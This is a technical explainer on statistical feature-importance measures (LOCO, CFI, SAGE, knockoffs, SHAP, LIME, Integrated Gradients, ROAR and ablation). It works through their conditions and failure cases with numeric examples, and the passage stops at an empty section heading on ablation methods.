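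With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, but predictor B is at a distance of 0.32 from the Bayes predictor. Its excess risk of 0.1 is about seven times the standard error of an estimate of the best attainable risk (0.014). An interval calculated without accounting for this excess risk would be far too optimistic.

The other conditions are milder. The measure of predictiveness must change smoothly with the population and be roughly quadratic around the best predictor. For classification accuracy, only a few cases can have a probability close to 1/2, where a tiny error changes the predicted class. The last condition limits the complexity of the learner, but cross-fitting removes it by testing each model on cases it has not seen. Under these conditions, the simple difference between the two measured performances is approximately normal when the true importance is positive. It also has the smallest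 large-sample variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve, and it needs no correction for bias.

Williamson and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with two independent features and a binary outcome, using 1,000 datasets at each sample size up to 4,000. Without cross-fitting, the 95% intervals from random forests, and from a weighted combination of several learners, contained the true importance too rarely. With cross-fitting, coverage approached 95% as the sample grew. The required rate is easy to reach with only two features. In further simulations with many irrelevant features, coverage was again low in small samples, but larger samples fixed this.

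*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, a conference paper by Paillard and colleagues, argues that modern learners are unlikely to meet the n^(−1/4) condition. For neural networks with d inputs, it cites typical rates slower than n^(−1/(d+2)). At that rate, halving the error with 20 inputs would take about four million (2²²) times as much data. Paillard and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes that depend on only a few combinations of the inputs are easier to learn. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, because the excess risks of the full and reduced models may partly cancel.

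### When the true importance is zero

The normal approximation fails when the true importance is zero, which is the value analysts most often want to test. If a feature has no LOCO importance under squared loss, the best predictors with and without it are the same function, so they have the same loss on every case. The sampling errors of the two risks then cancel, leaving only the errors from training, which have no standard distribution for flexible learners. The estimated standard error also shrinks towards zero, so dividing the estimate by it does not give a standard normal variable.

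X2 in the running example illustrates this. Suppose an analyst fits both models by least squares to n cases and compares them on n new ones. The expected excess risk is about 2/n for the model with both features and 1/n for the model without X2, so the LOCO estimate for X2 averages about −1/n. The standard error is also proportional to 1/n, because both models approach x1 and their losses become nearly equal, so the bias never becomes negligible relative to it. A nominal 95% interval contains 0 only about 92% of the time, however large n is. With four times as many test cases as training cases, coverage falls to about 83%.

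Williamson and colleagues fix the test by splitting the sample. They estimate the best risk with the feature on one part of the data and the best risk without it on another. The two sampling errors are then independent and can't cancel, so the difference has an ordinary standard error even when the importance is zero. The fix fails only if all the features together have no predictive value. The condition on the rate still applies, because a difference between the two excess risks shifts the estimate.

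Sample splitting requires many test cases when the importance is small. Each of the near-identical measurements from the earlier example has a LOCO importance of 0.005. Even if we knew both best predictors exactly, we would need about two million test cases for an 80% chance of detecting this importance with a one-sided test at the 5% level. About 5,000 would be enough if we compared the two predictors on the same cases, but that comparison fails when the importance is zero.

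In a large sample, even a trivial importance can be statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore also test whether the importance exceeds a threshold chosen by the analyst. This test needs sample splitting too, because its null hypothesis, that the importance is below the threshold, includes zero importance. In their simulations with a threshold of zero, the test had the intended false positive rate with cross-fitting but too high a rate without it.

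They applied it to 611 laboratory-made HIV particles, predicting from the viral proteins whether an antibody called VRC01 neutralises each one. They tested 13 groups of protein features. With performance measured by AUC, the sites that bind CD4, a receptor on human cells, had a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹. This finding agrees with laboratory experiments. Four other groups had p-values below 10⁻⁵. But the comparison model used only geographic region, so these results do not show that any group adds information to the other twelve.

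### How excess risk affects each score

Paillard and colleagues drop the n^(−1/4) condition and require only that the trained model's losses approach those of the best predictor and that the best predictor's loss has finite variance. The error of LOCO is then the difference between two excess risks, plus sampling noise. They prove a similar result for SAGE, whose error is a weighted average of such differences over all subsets of features. If excess risk shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, it dominates the error in both cases.

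For CFI and PFI, the paper argues that the excess risk cancels because the same model appears in both terms. A short calculation for squared loss confirms this for CFI. Write μ for the Bayes predictor, h for the model's error f − μ, and X′ for the features after the replacement. Then

CFI(f) = CFI(μ) + 2E[(μ(X′) − μ(X)) h(X′)] + E[h(X′)²] − E[h(X)²]

The last term is the excess risk, and the term before it is the mean squared error of f on the altered inputs. Conditional replacement leaves the distribution of the features unchanged, so these two terms cancel.

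PFI has the same formula, but shuffling changes the distribution of the inputs, so the last two terms need not cancel. For X2 under B, they are 0.5 and 0.1. The middle term is zero because μ does not use x2, so the difference of 0.4 is the whole PFI of X2, which would be 0 for the Bayes predictor. Paillard and colleagues assume that every combination of feature values can occur, which ensures that the error on shuffled inputs eventually vanishes, but that error can still differ from the excess risk at any given sample size.

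CFI can still be less accurate than LOCO despite the cancellation, because the remaining error is proportional to h, whereas excess risk is proportional to h², which is smaller when h is small. With B as the full model and 0.8x2 as the reduced one, the estimated LOCO importance of X1 is 0.26 instead of 0.36. The CFI of X1 under B is 0.36 instead of 0.72, a much larger relative error. The paper describes the remaining term as the average of f − μ, which is 0 for B. In the formula above, however, the term is a weighted average, so it can be large even when the plain average is 0.

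### Averaging the models or the scores

The distinction matters for an analyst who has trained several models. She can average their predictions and score the combined model, or score each model and average the scores. Under squared loss, CFI is linear in the model's error, so both procedures have the same estimand. For LOCO the estimands differ, because averaging the predictions makes a better predictor, while averaging the scores reduces random variation but leaves each model's excess risk unchanged.

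Paillard and colleagues quantify the gain for squared loss. If B models (here B is a number, not the predictor) have predictions with equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average is smaller by the factor

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

They conclude that the error of LOCO shrinks by the same factor, up to sampling noise. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error to 55% of its original size, and adding more models could never reduce it below 50%. The last line of the proof misprints the factor as 1 + (1 − ρ)/B, which would mean that averaging increases the error.

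The proof splits each excess risk into squared bias and variance. It uses the fact that averaging many models changes only the variance, so the average has the same bias as a single model. However, the biases drop out of the LOCO error only if the full and reduced models also have equal squared biases, which the paper does not state as an assumption. The factor must also be the same for both models.

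If the squared biases differ, averaging can make the LOCO score less accurate, even though it improves the predictions both with and without the feature. Suppose that removing the feature raises the squared bias by 0.04 and lowers the variance by 0.04. For single models, the two effects cancel and the LOCO score is right on average. After averaging ten models with a correlation of 0.5, the reduction in variance shrinks to 0.022, so the score is too high by 0.018.

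The experiments suggest that this is not the typical case. On Friedman 1, a standard simulated benchmark, the features are uniform between 0 and 1 and the outcome is

Y = 10 sin(πX₀X₁) + 20(X₂ − 0.5)² + 10X₃ + 5X₄ + noise

with as much noise as signal. Paillard and colleagues added 15 irrelevant features, trained neural networks and random forests on random resamples of the data, and repeated the experiment 100 times. As the true importance they took the value estimated from 100,000 cases. Scoring the averaged model gave a lower squared error for both LOCO and SAGE, and it separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Averaging the scores sometimes had the lower variance, but its bias was large enough to make it worse overall. For CFI and PFI the two procedures hardly differed, even though the averaged models predicted much better.

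The largest application used blood samples from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. From 2,922 proteins, the researchers kept the 50 with the strongest individual linear associations with body mass index and used them to predict it. They trained ten sets of boosted trees with different settings. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance, while the individual models explained 54% on average. Both procedures gave high LOCO scores to well-known markers of body fat such as leptin. Two proteins related to insulin, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, stood out only when the researchers scored the averaged model.

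Earlier biological work links both proteins to fat mass or insulin, which supports the result, but the true importances are unknown. The error bars show the standard deviation over five folds that share most of their training data, so they are not confidence intervals. The settings included learning rates as high as 1, which probably made some individual models poor and the benefit of averaging unusually large.

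### Testing with synthetic copies of the features

Sometimes an analyst only needs to know which features carry information about Y that the others lack. Testing whether Y is independent of a feature given the others can be easier than estimating how much accuracy the feature adds, especially when the distribution of the features is well understood.

In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) assume that this distribution is known exactly and make no assumption about how Y depends on the features. Their method, model-X knockoffs, controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. It creates a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of every feature without using Y. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.

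The copies must be constructed jointly, because independent conditional draws would not satisfy this requirement. In the running example, drawing a copy of X1 given X2 and a copy of X2 given X1 produces two copies with a correlation of 0.51 instead of 0.8.

The analyst then trains a model on the original features and the knockoffs together and computes, for each feature, the importance of the original minus that of its knockoff. Call this difference W. For a feature that is irrelevant given the others, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have W above t. For a target rate q, the analyst selects every feature with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

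(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

The guarantee holds at any sample size and for any importance score that treats original features and their knockoffs alike, although the method finds fewer relevant features when the score is poor. In data from a British study of Crohn's disease, the method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

Researchers can realistically know the distribution of the features in some genetic experiments and in studies of computer simulations, where they control the inputs. Assuming that the distribution is known is also plausible when many more cases have recorded features than recorded outcomes. Candès and colleagues report that the method still worked in their experiments when the distribution was estimated, but the exact guarantee no longer applies in that case.

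The selection rule is of little use with few features, because the 1 in the numerator means that a target of 0.1 leads to selecting either at least ten features or none. Watson and Wright (2019) raise this objection in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* and add that the procedure provides no confidence intervals for individual features.

The conditional predictive impact is conditional feature importance (CFI) with a significance test. The analyst replaces the feature's values with those of its knockoff and applies a paired t-test to the differences in loss. With valid knockoffs and a large test set, this controls the false positive rate for each feature. Analysts who test many features need a further correction. Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate in exploratory work and the probability of any false positive in confirmatory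 work.

Zero importance causes no difficulty here. If Y is independent of a feature given the others, the feature's CFI is zero for every model, but the differences in loss still vary from case to case when the model uses the feature. For X2 under B, their standard deviation is 0.87, so the t-test has an ordinary standard error. Under A, every difference is exactly zero, so there is no reason to reject the null hypothesis.

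The test requires replacement values drawn from the correct conditional distribution. When the sampler assumed the wrong correlation, X2 received a spurious CFI of 0.05. With 10,000 test cases, that value is about five standard errors from zero, so the test would almost certainly produce a false discovery. More test data would make this error more likely.

Floodgate, which Lu Zhang and Lucas Janson proposed in 2020, gives a lower confidence bound for LOCO importance itself. It requires the distribution of the feature given the others, but no accurate model of Y. Under squared loss, half of the CFI of any model f equals the average covariance between f and the Bayes predictor given the other features. Since a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations,

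LOCO(j) ≥ (CFI(f)/2)² / E[Var(f(X) | X without j)]

for every f whose predictions vary with feature j. Floodgate computes a lower confidence limit for the right-hand side. For X1 under B, the right-hand side is 0.18²/0.09 = 0.36, exactly the LOCO importance, even though B is not the best predictor. The bound depends on how f varies with x1 when x2 is fixed, and in that respect B is proportional to the Bayes predictor. A model can also be too poor to help. The predictor x1² gives a bound of 0. Floodgate can therefore show that a feature matters, but never that it does not.

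### Why some assumption is unavoidable

All these methods assume something about the distribution of the features or about how well a model can learn. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that useful tests of conditional independence need such assumptions when the variables are continuous. Suppose a test of whether Y is independent of X given Z has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds. Then its probability of detecting dependence is also at most 5%, whatever the true distribution and however large the sample, so it is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

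A variant of the running example shows why. Suppose Y depends on X1 only through its value rounded to six decimals, and the digits of X2 from the tenth decimal onwards encode that rounded value. No ordinary analysis would reveal either change. But X2 now determines everything about X1 that affects Y, so Y is independent of X1 given X2, and the LOCO importance of X1 falls from 0.36 to 0. A test that detects X1's importance in the original population would almost always give the same result here, where it is false. A test that avoided this error would also fail to detect X1's importance in the original population.

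The theorem requires the conditioning variable Z to be continuous. If Z takes only two values, the analyst can test for independence by shuffling within each group, which is always valid. A valid test is also possible if the analyst knows the distribution of X given Z, and model-X knockoffs and the conditional predictive impact rely on such knowledge.

Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on regression instead. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating the conditional means shrinks faster than 1/n. It is enough for each regression to converge faster than n^(−1/4), the rate in the conditions for LOCO. This condition rules out predictors that depend on the tenth decimal of a feature, since no regression method would learn them. The test can still miss some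 kinds of dependence. In the exclusive-or example, it fails to detect the dependence between X1 and Y because their correlation is positive when X2 is 0 and negative when X2 is 1, and the two cancel.

The theorem also limits confidence bounds. Conditional independence implies a LOCO importance of zero, so rejecting independence whenever a lower confidence bound for LOCO is positive would be a valid test. A 95% lower bound that holds for every continuous distribution can therefore be positive at most 5% of the time, even for a very important feature. The 2016 papers that introduced and extended LOCO have "distribution-free" and "assumption-free" in their titles, but they do not contradict the theorem, because their intervals concern the risks of already fitted models, which the analyst can measure directly on an independent test sample.

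## What SHAP, gradients and other heuristic scores measure

LOCO, PFI, CFI and SAGE all compare expected losses. Many of the most common scores do not, including SHAP, LIME, image saliency maps and the importance scores built into tree software. Most of these never use the outcome Y.

### Three choices behind a removal score

The researchers who proposed SAGE also worked out how it relates to these methods. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 existing methods by three choices:

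1. How the method removes features from the model.
2. Which output it watches while features are missing.
3. How it summarises the effects of many removals in one score per feature.

Any combination is possible, and the paper's experiments fill in more than 60 new ones.

| Method | Removal | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Remove one feature at a time |
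| LIME for images | Set to a default, such as grey | One prediction | Fit a linear model |
| SHAP | Average over the missing features | One prediction | Shapley value |
| LossSHAP | Average over the missing features | Loss on one case | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Average over the missing features | Loss over the population | Shapley value |
| Permutation importance | Draw from the feature's own distribution | Loss over the population | Remove one feature at a time |
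| LOCO | Train a separate model | Loss over the population | Remove one feature at a time |

SHAP and SAGE differ only in the output they measure. For one case x, SHAP applies Shapley's formula to the average prediction given the features in a subset S, so its scores sum to f(x) minus the model's average prediction. Occlusion summarises effects in the same way as permutation importance, but it measures a prediction and replaces the feature with a constant. LIME differs from the risk-based scores in both the output it measures and how it summarises effects.

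The scheme fits permutation importance only loosely, because the scheme's formula averages the predictions over the replacement values before computing the loss. X1 therefore gets a score of 1 under predictor A instead of 2, as in the Ishwaran–Kogalur version of the forest measure.

Some methods also fail to remove a feature completely. For example, blurring part of an image leaves large shapes visible. Covert and colleagues require the output to stay the same when only the removed features change. Neither blurring nor LIME's procedure for tabular data meets this condition.

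### Why mean absolute SHAP is not a loss measure

A SHAP score describes one prediction. To rank features over a dataset, analysts usually average each feature's absolute SHAP values. Ewald and colleagues point out that this average depends only on the prediction function, not on the true outcomes.

With marginal removal, the SHAP values of predictor B are x1/2 and x2/2. Both have a mean absolute value of 0.40, although X1 contributes more to B's accuracy (the marginal SAGE values are 0.55 and 0.35). The equal scores correctly measure how far each feature moves B's predictions, but not whether it moves them towards the outcome.

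The difference is largest for a model fitted to noise. Let Y be 1 or −1 with equal chance, let X be a standard normal feature unrelated to Y, and suppose training on a small sample has produced the model x/2. The mean absolute SHAP value of X is again 0.40, because the predictions vary with X. But this variation makes the predictions worse. The model has a risk of 1.25, compared with 1 for the constant prediction 0, so the SAGE value of X is −0.25.

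More generally, suppose that Y equals a·X plus independent noise and the model is c·x. The SAGE value is then

a² − (c − a)² = c(2a − c)

while the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.80 times the absolute value of c. A model whose slope is twice the correct one has a SAGE value of exactly zero. If it exaggerates the slope further, or gets the sign wrong, SAGE is negative. Covert and colleagues guarantee non-negative values only for optimal models.

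Estimating SAGE values requires data that were not used to fit the model. Suppose a least-squares model without an intercept is fitted to 40 cases, with 20 independent standard normal features and an unrelated outcome of variance 1. On the training data, the model reduces the average squared error from about 1 to about 0.5, so the SAGE values computed there sum to about 0.5. On new data, the risk rises to about 2.05, and the SAGE values sum to about −1.05. Each feature's mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.14 on either set, because the features have the same distribution in both.

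Mean absolute SHAP is still useful to an engineer who wants to know which inputs could change a deployed model's decisions, because it captures large effects whether or not they improve accuracy. It is the wrong score for deciding which measurements carry information about a disease.

### SHAP applied to the loss

LossSHAP is SHAP with the model's output replaced by the loss on one case with a known outcome. A feature's score is the fall in loss attributed to it. In the noise example, the model predicts 1 when x = 2, and the SHAP value of X is 1 whatever the outcome. If the outcome is 1, the loss falls from 1 to 0, so LossSHAP is 1. If the outcome is −1, the loss rises from 1 to 4, so LossSHAP is −3. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average LossSHAP at x = 2 is −1. Averaging over all values of X gives the SAGE value of −0.25.

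LossSHAP thus connects explanations of single predictions to risk-based importance. An analyst generally cannot calculate risk-based importance from finished SHAP values and the outcomes, because the loss is not a linear function of the prediction. The calculation requires the predictions for each subset of features. Explaining every case separately and then averaging also takes a lot of computation, so Covert and colleagues estimate SAGE directly by sampling.

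A negative LossSHAP value for a single case is weak evidence of a fault in the model. Predictor A is the best possible predictor in the running example, but when x1 = 1 and the noise is −1, the outcome is 0 and using X1 raises the loss from 0 to 1. Only an average over many cases can distinguish a misleading feature from the effect of noise.

### LIME on simple functions

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the predictor's behaviour around one case. Let z be a list of zeros and ones that records which features keep their original values, let x_z be the input after replacing the others, and let π(z) be a weight that increases with the number of features kept. LIME chooses the constant a and the coefficients b to minimise

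Σ π(z) · (f(x_z) − a − Σ b_j z_j)²

and reports b_j as the score of feature j. It can also limit how many features get a nonzero score.

If the predictor is linear, with weight w_j and replacement value r_j for feature j, then keeping feature j rather than replacing it adds w_j(x_j − r_j) to the prediction, whatever happens to the other features. The linear model therefore fits perfectly, and b_j = w_j(x_j − r_j) for any choice of π. This score is proportional to the weight, which agrees with Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg's theory of LIME on linear functions.

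When features interact, their scores can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose a model predicts the exclusive-or of two coins, the input is (1, 1), and the replacement value is 0. The prediction is 0 with both coins kept, 1 with only one kept, and 0 with neither. If nearly all the weight goes to inputs with at most one replacement, each coin scores about −1, its score under occlusion. If all four inputs have equal weight, each coin scores 0. Whether the coins look influential therefore depends on how quickly the user makes π fall. Covert and colleagues note that one particular choice of weights makes a regression of this kind produce the Shapley value.

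For tabular data, LIME by default cuts each numerical feature into bins and draws the replacement from a bin that does not contain x_j, so the replacement depends on the value it is supposed to remove. Suppose the bins are quartiles and the predictor is A. At x1 = 0.67, just below the top quartile, replacement values average −0.11 and X1 scores 0.78. At x1 = 0.68, just above the boundary, they average −0.42 and X1 scores 1.10, although the prediction changes by only 0.01.

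### Saliency and Integrated Gradients

Gradient methods don't remove features. They measure how the output responds to small changes, which takes little computation for a neural network with thousands of pixels as inputs. The saliency of feature j at input x is

S_j(x) = |∂f(x)/∂x_j|

Integrated Gradients (IG) compares x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

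IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_j dt

where t runs from 0 to 1. For a differentiable predictor, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). Hentschel's division of the loss uses the same construction with the loss in place of the prediction, so it is to Integrated Gradients what LossSHAP is to SHAP.

Here are the scores of predictor B at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, with 0 as the baseline for Integrated Gradients:

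| Method | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, marginal removal | 1 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, conditional removal | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| LIME with quartile bins | 1.21 | 0.71 |

Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP agree because B is linear and both features have mean 0. All six rows would be the same if Y were pure noise.

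If a predictor does not use a feature, saliency and Integrated Gradients are both zero for that feature. Raskutti and colleagues show that a zero score does not prove that the predictor does not use the feature. Saliency is zero wherever the function is locally flat, which often happens when a classifier is very confident. They applied several methods to ten images of the digit 0, five that a neural network classified with the highest confidence and five with the lowest. The saliency maps for the high-confidence images were almost blank. Integrated Gradients still produced a pattern for these images, because the gradients were large along the path from the black image to the digit.

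Saliency can be zero almost everywhere for a feature that the model uses. Predictor C outputs x1, plus 100 when x1 is above 2 and x2 is below −2. Its derivative with respect to x2 is zero wherever it exists, because x2 changes the output only through a jump. A decision tree's output changes only through such jumps, so saliency gives every feature in a tree a score of zero.

Integrated Gradients can give a feature a score of zero for two other reasons. First, the score contains the factor x_j − x′_j, so a feature whose value equals the baseline scores zero. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel always scores zero. Second, effects along the path can cancel. The function x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 equals the exclusive-or when both inputs are 0 or 1. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each input falls steadily from 1 to −1, so both inputs score zero, although flipping either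 one at (1, 1) would change the output.

### Which zeros are informative

Raskutti and colleagues sort methods by how well a population score of zero matches the kind of irrelevance each method targets. A one-way guarantee means an irrelevant feature always scores zero, though a relevant feature might too. Exact identification means the score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. The table below is a reduced version of theirs. In it, partial dependence is the average prediction as one feature varies while the others keep their own distribution. Causal Shapley values apply Shapley's formula to the average prediction after setting features by intervention.

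| Score | Irrelevance it targets | Result | Main condition or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with Y | Marginal | Exact identification | None |
| Shah and Peters's regression test | Conditional | One-way guarantee | Accurate conditional means |
| LOCO | Risk-based | Exact identification | Population risks |
| MinShap | Risk-based, given all other features | Exact identification | Null monotonicity |
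| Shapley values of the risk | Risk-based | Counterexample | Averaging over subsets |
| Causal Shapley values | Causal | One-way guarantee | Interventions are well defined |
| Saliency | Functional, near one input | One-way guarantee | Differentiable predictor |
| Integrated Gradients | Functional, along the path | One-way guarantee | Differentiable predictor |
| Partial dependence | No average effect on predictions | Exact identification | Population average |
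| Impurity importance | Unclear | Counterexample | Duplicated features |

Partial dependence is "exact" because its target is defined as a flat partial dependence curve, so the label doesn't show that the score is good. If a model predicts the product of two independent features with mean zero, both curves are flat even though the model uses both features. LOCO is exact for a similar reason, since risk-based irrelevance is defined as zero LOCO importance.

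Whether the chain from X1 to Y is a counterexample for Shapley values also depends on the definition of irrelevance. Under Kohavi and John's definition, conditional SAGE would be exact for an optimal model when the loss is the negative log-likelihood.

The guarantee for causal Shapley values needs a stronger condition than the one printed with it, which considers interventions only on the feature itself. In the exclusive-or example, setting one coin leaves the average prediction at 1/2, but setting both changes it, so each coin's causal Shapley value is 0.25 or −0.25. The guarantee holds under the condition used in the proof, that setting the feature has no effect whichever other features are also set.

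In simulations where the true function was known, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and the variance of the partial dependence curve flagged the same features in all ten settings. When the function contained pairs of nearly identical features, these methods gave high scores to both features in each pair. Their agreement suggests that which of these methods one uses matters less than whether one studies the function or the attainable risk.

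### Impurity importance in trees

Impurity importance, also called mean decrease impurity, does use the outcome Y. A regression tree chooses each split to reduce the variance of Y within the resulting groups. A feature's score is the sum of these reductions over all splits on that feature, each weighted by the share of training cases that reach the split. A forest averages the scores over its trees. Classification trees use entropy or a similar measure instead of variance.

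The impurity reductions, summed over all features, equal the total drop in squared error on the tree's training data. Impurity importance therefore divides a total among the features, much as SAGE does, but that total is a reduction in training error, and each feature's share depends on how the tree chooses its splits.

In two idealised cases, the expected score is a familiar population quantity. Suppose that every feature has a few possible values and that the data are unlimited. Each tree picks an unused feature at random at every node, makes one branch per value, and continues until it has used all the features. The features then appear in a uniformly random order along any path. Splitting on feature j after the features in S reduces the variance, on average, by v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), so the expected score is the Shapley value of the attainable risk. With entropy in place of variance, the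 contributions are differences in mutual information. Gilles Louppe and colleagues published a theorem for this case in 2013.

In the other case, which Erwan Scornet analysed in 2020, the features are independent and the outcome's mean is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. A split on feature j then reduces only the variance of feature j's function. As the leaves shrink, the score approaches the full variance of that function, which is also feature j's LOCO importance.

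With correlated features, the score depends on a tuning parameter, even when the population and the loss stay the same. Each split in a forest is usually limited to a random selection of features, and the parameter is the size of that selection. In the running example, if both features are available at every split, a tree with unlimited data never splits on X2, because the best way to divide cases by x1 is a threshold on x1 itself. X1 then scores 1 and X2 scores 0. If only one randomly chosen feature is available at each split, half of the trees start with X2. That first split reduces the variance by 0.41, so the average score of X2 is at least 0.20.

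Real data add a bias towards features with many values, even when no feature is related to Y. Grouping n training cases by a categorical feature with k values reduces the sum of squared deviations by a fraction (k − 1)/(n − 1) on average. With 100 cases, a feature with two values accounts for about 1% of the variance by chance, and a feature with 50 values accounts for about half. A unique patient number would account for all of it. As in the noise example, this reduction does not carry over to fresh data. If the outcome has variance 1 and each of the 50 groups has two training cases, predicting a new case from its group's mean raises the expected squared error by 0.49 compared with predicting the overall mean.

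### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers have no true ranking of features against which to judge heuristic rankings. They can instead delete the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much accuracy the model loses. But a network that was not trained on images with missing pixels may fail because such images differ from its training images, whichever pixels are missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore retrain the network after the deletion. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

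1. Train a network and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each setting, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly as the top-ranked pixels are deleted. The measured accuracy estimates what this kind of network can attain without those pixels, so ROAR resembles LOCO for a group of features, except that the group differs from image to image.

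Retraining greatly reduces the loss of accuracy when pixels are deleted. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network reached 76.68% accuracy on intact images. After random deletion of 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The drop to 0.5% occurred mostly because the original network had not been trained on damaged images.

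The researchers tested 18 methods on ImageNet and two smaller image collections, one of birds and one of food. Three gradient methods (raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than random deletion at every deletion level, and no better than an edge detector that does not use the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over 15 noisy copies of each image, did not help. Squaring the scores before averaging, or taking their variance instead of their mean (VarGrad), gave rankings far better than random.

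Smaller experiments found the same weakness in Integrated Gradients. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the accuracy of retrained models did not drop until 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) concludes that a method can satisfy its axioms and still rank features badly.

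### What a ROAR score leaves open

"Badly" here refers to information in the images, which the original network may not use. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features, because it scores a series of retrained models. For example, predictor B uses X2, but deleting X2 and retraining does not reduce accuracy, so a correct explanation of B would score poorly under ROAR.

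Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original model, and that if it does not, either the inputs were uninformative or other inputs carry the same information. To account for this redundancy, they test several levels of deletion and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. In an artificial dataset with 16 features, they deliberately ranked the 4 informative ones last, and accuracy stayed level until the deletions reached those 4, at 75% of features.

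The shape of the area deleted from an image matters more than its content, because a network can reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't reconstruct a whole missing part, such as a bird's head. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random deletions on photographs of 200 bird species. Retrained accuracy was 71% after deleting half of the pixels at scattered positions, but 28% after deleting a single rectangle of the same total area.

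Blurring an attribution map makes the deleted area more compact without using the network. By the data processing inequality, processing the map alone cannot add information about the network. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each value with the largest value nearby improved it in 74. Across unprocessed maps, a measure of map roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and how much was deleted.

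The 81 comparisons share datasets and methods, so they are not independent. It is also unclear how much information the blurred maps lose, because a Gaussian blur can in principle be undone, but the argument holds as long as they gain none. The 2021 study of CIFAR-10 also supports this conclusion, since the study's own method scored as well as the two best methods once its maps were smoothed.

The bias may be one reason VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad did well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted more scattered pixels, and they left the reason to future work. Compact deletions would have lowered accuracy even if the maps contained no information about the network. It is unknown how much of the two methods' advantage this explains.

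Song and colleagues also construct a case in which a map with no information about the model gets the better score. X1 and X2 are fair coins, and Y equals X1. The model relies on one of the coins, chosen at random, and an informative map correctly marks that coin. Deleting the marked coin leaves X1 in place half the time, and a retrained model can then predict Y perfectly. A map that always marks X1 prevents this. It scores better because it marks the coin that determines Y, even when the model relies on the useless X2.

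ROAR's deletions can also leak information. Attribution maps depend on the class the network predicts, so the pattern of missing pixels may reveal that class to the retrained network. If a map outlines a bird precisely, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves the bird's silhouette. This raises retrained accuracy and worsens the map's score, which may partly explain why some methods did worse than random. ROAD (remove and debias), a 2022 successor by Rong and colleagues, changes the deletion procedure to reduce this leakage. Blurring improved the ROAD score too, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

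Later proposals include GOAR, a geometric version of ROAR meant not to depend on the choice of coordinates, and F-Fidelity, which also addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR score alone and suggest also reporting how rough the maps are, but they do not recommend abandoning ROAR. A comparison with random deletions of the same shape would be a stricter control than the original benchmark's scattered random pixels.

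## Expected loss as a measure of importance inside neural networks

To learn how a network computes its output, researchers delete parts of the network as well as parts of its input. A part can be a neuron (a number computed inside the network), an attention head (a unit in a language model that moves information between words) or a learned direction (a weighted combination of neurons that may represent a concept). Researchers delete a part by replacing its value with an uninformative one and leaving the rest of the network unchanged, which is called ablation. The part's importance is the resulting rise in expected loss.

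Write f(x) for the network's output and f_a(x) for its output when the part has the value a instead of its usual value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the importance of the part as

Δ = E[L(f_a(X), f(X))]

where the expectation runs over the inputs of one task. The loss compares the ablated output with the network's own output instead of the true outcome Y. For language models they use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The intact network has a loss of zero by this measure, so Δ is never negative.

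The two targets can lead to opposite conclusions about a feature's importance. In the earlier example of the model x/2 fitted to pure noise, replacing x with 0 gives a Δ of 0.25 but lowers the risk on Y by 0.25. Li and Janson prefer the network's own output because they want to explain what the network does, including its mistakes. Using this output also makes estimation easier, since a text has only one next word at each position, while the network gives a probability for every possible word.

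### Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation

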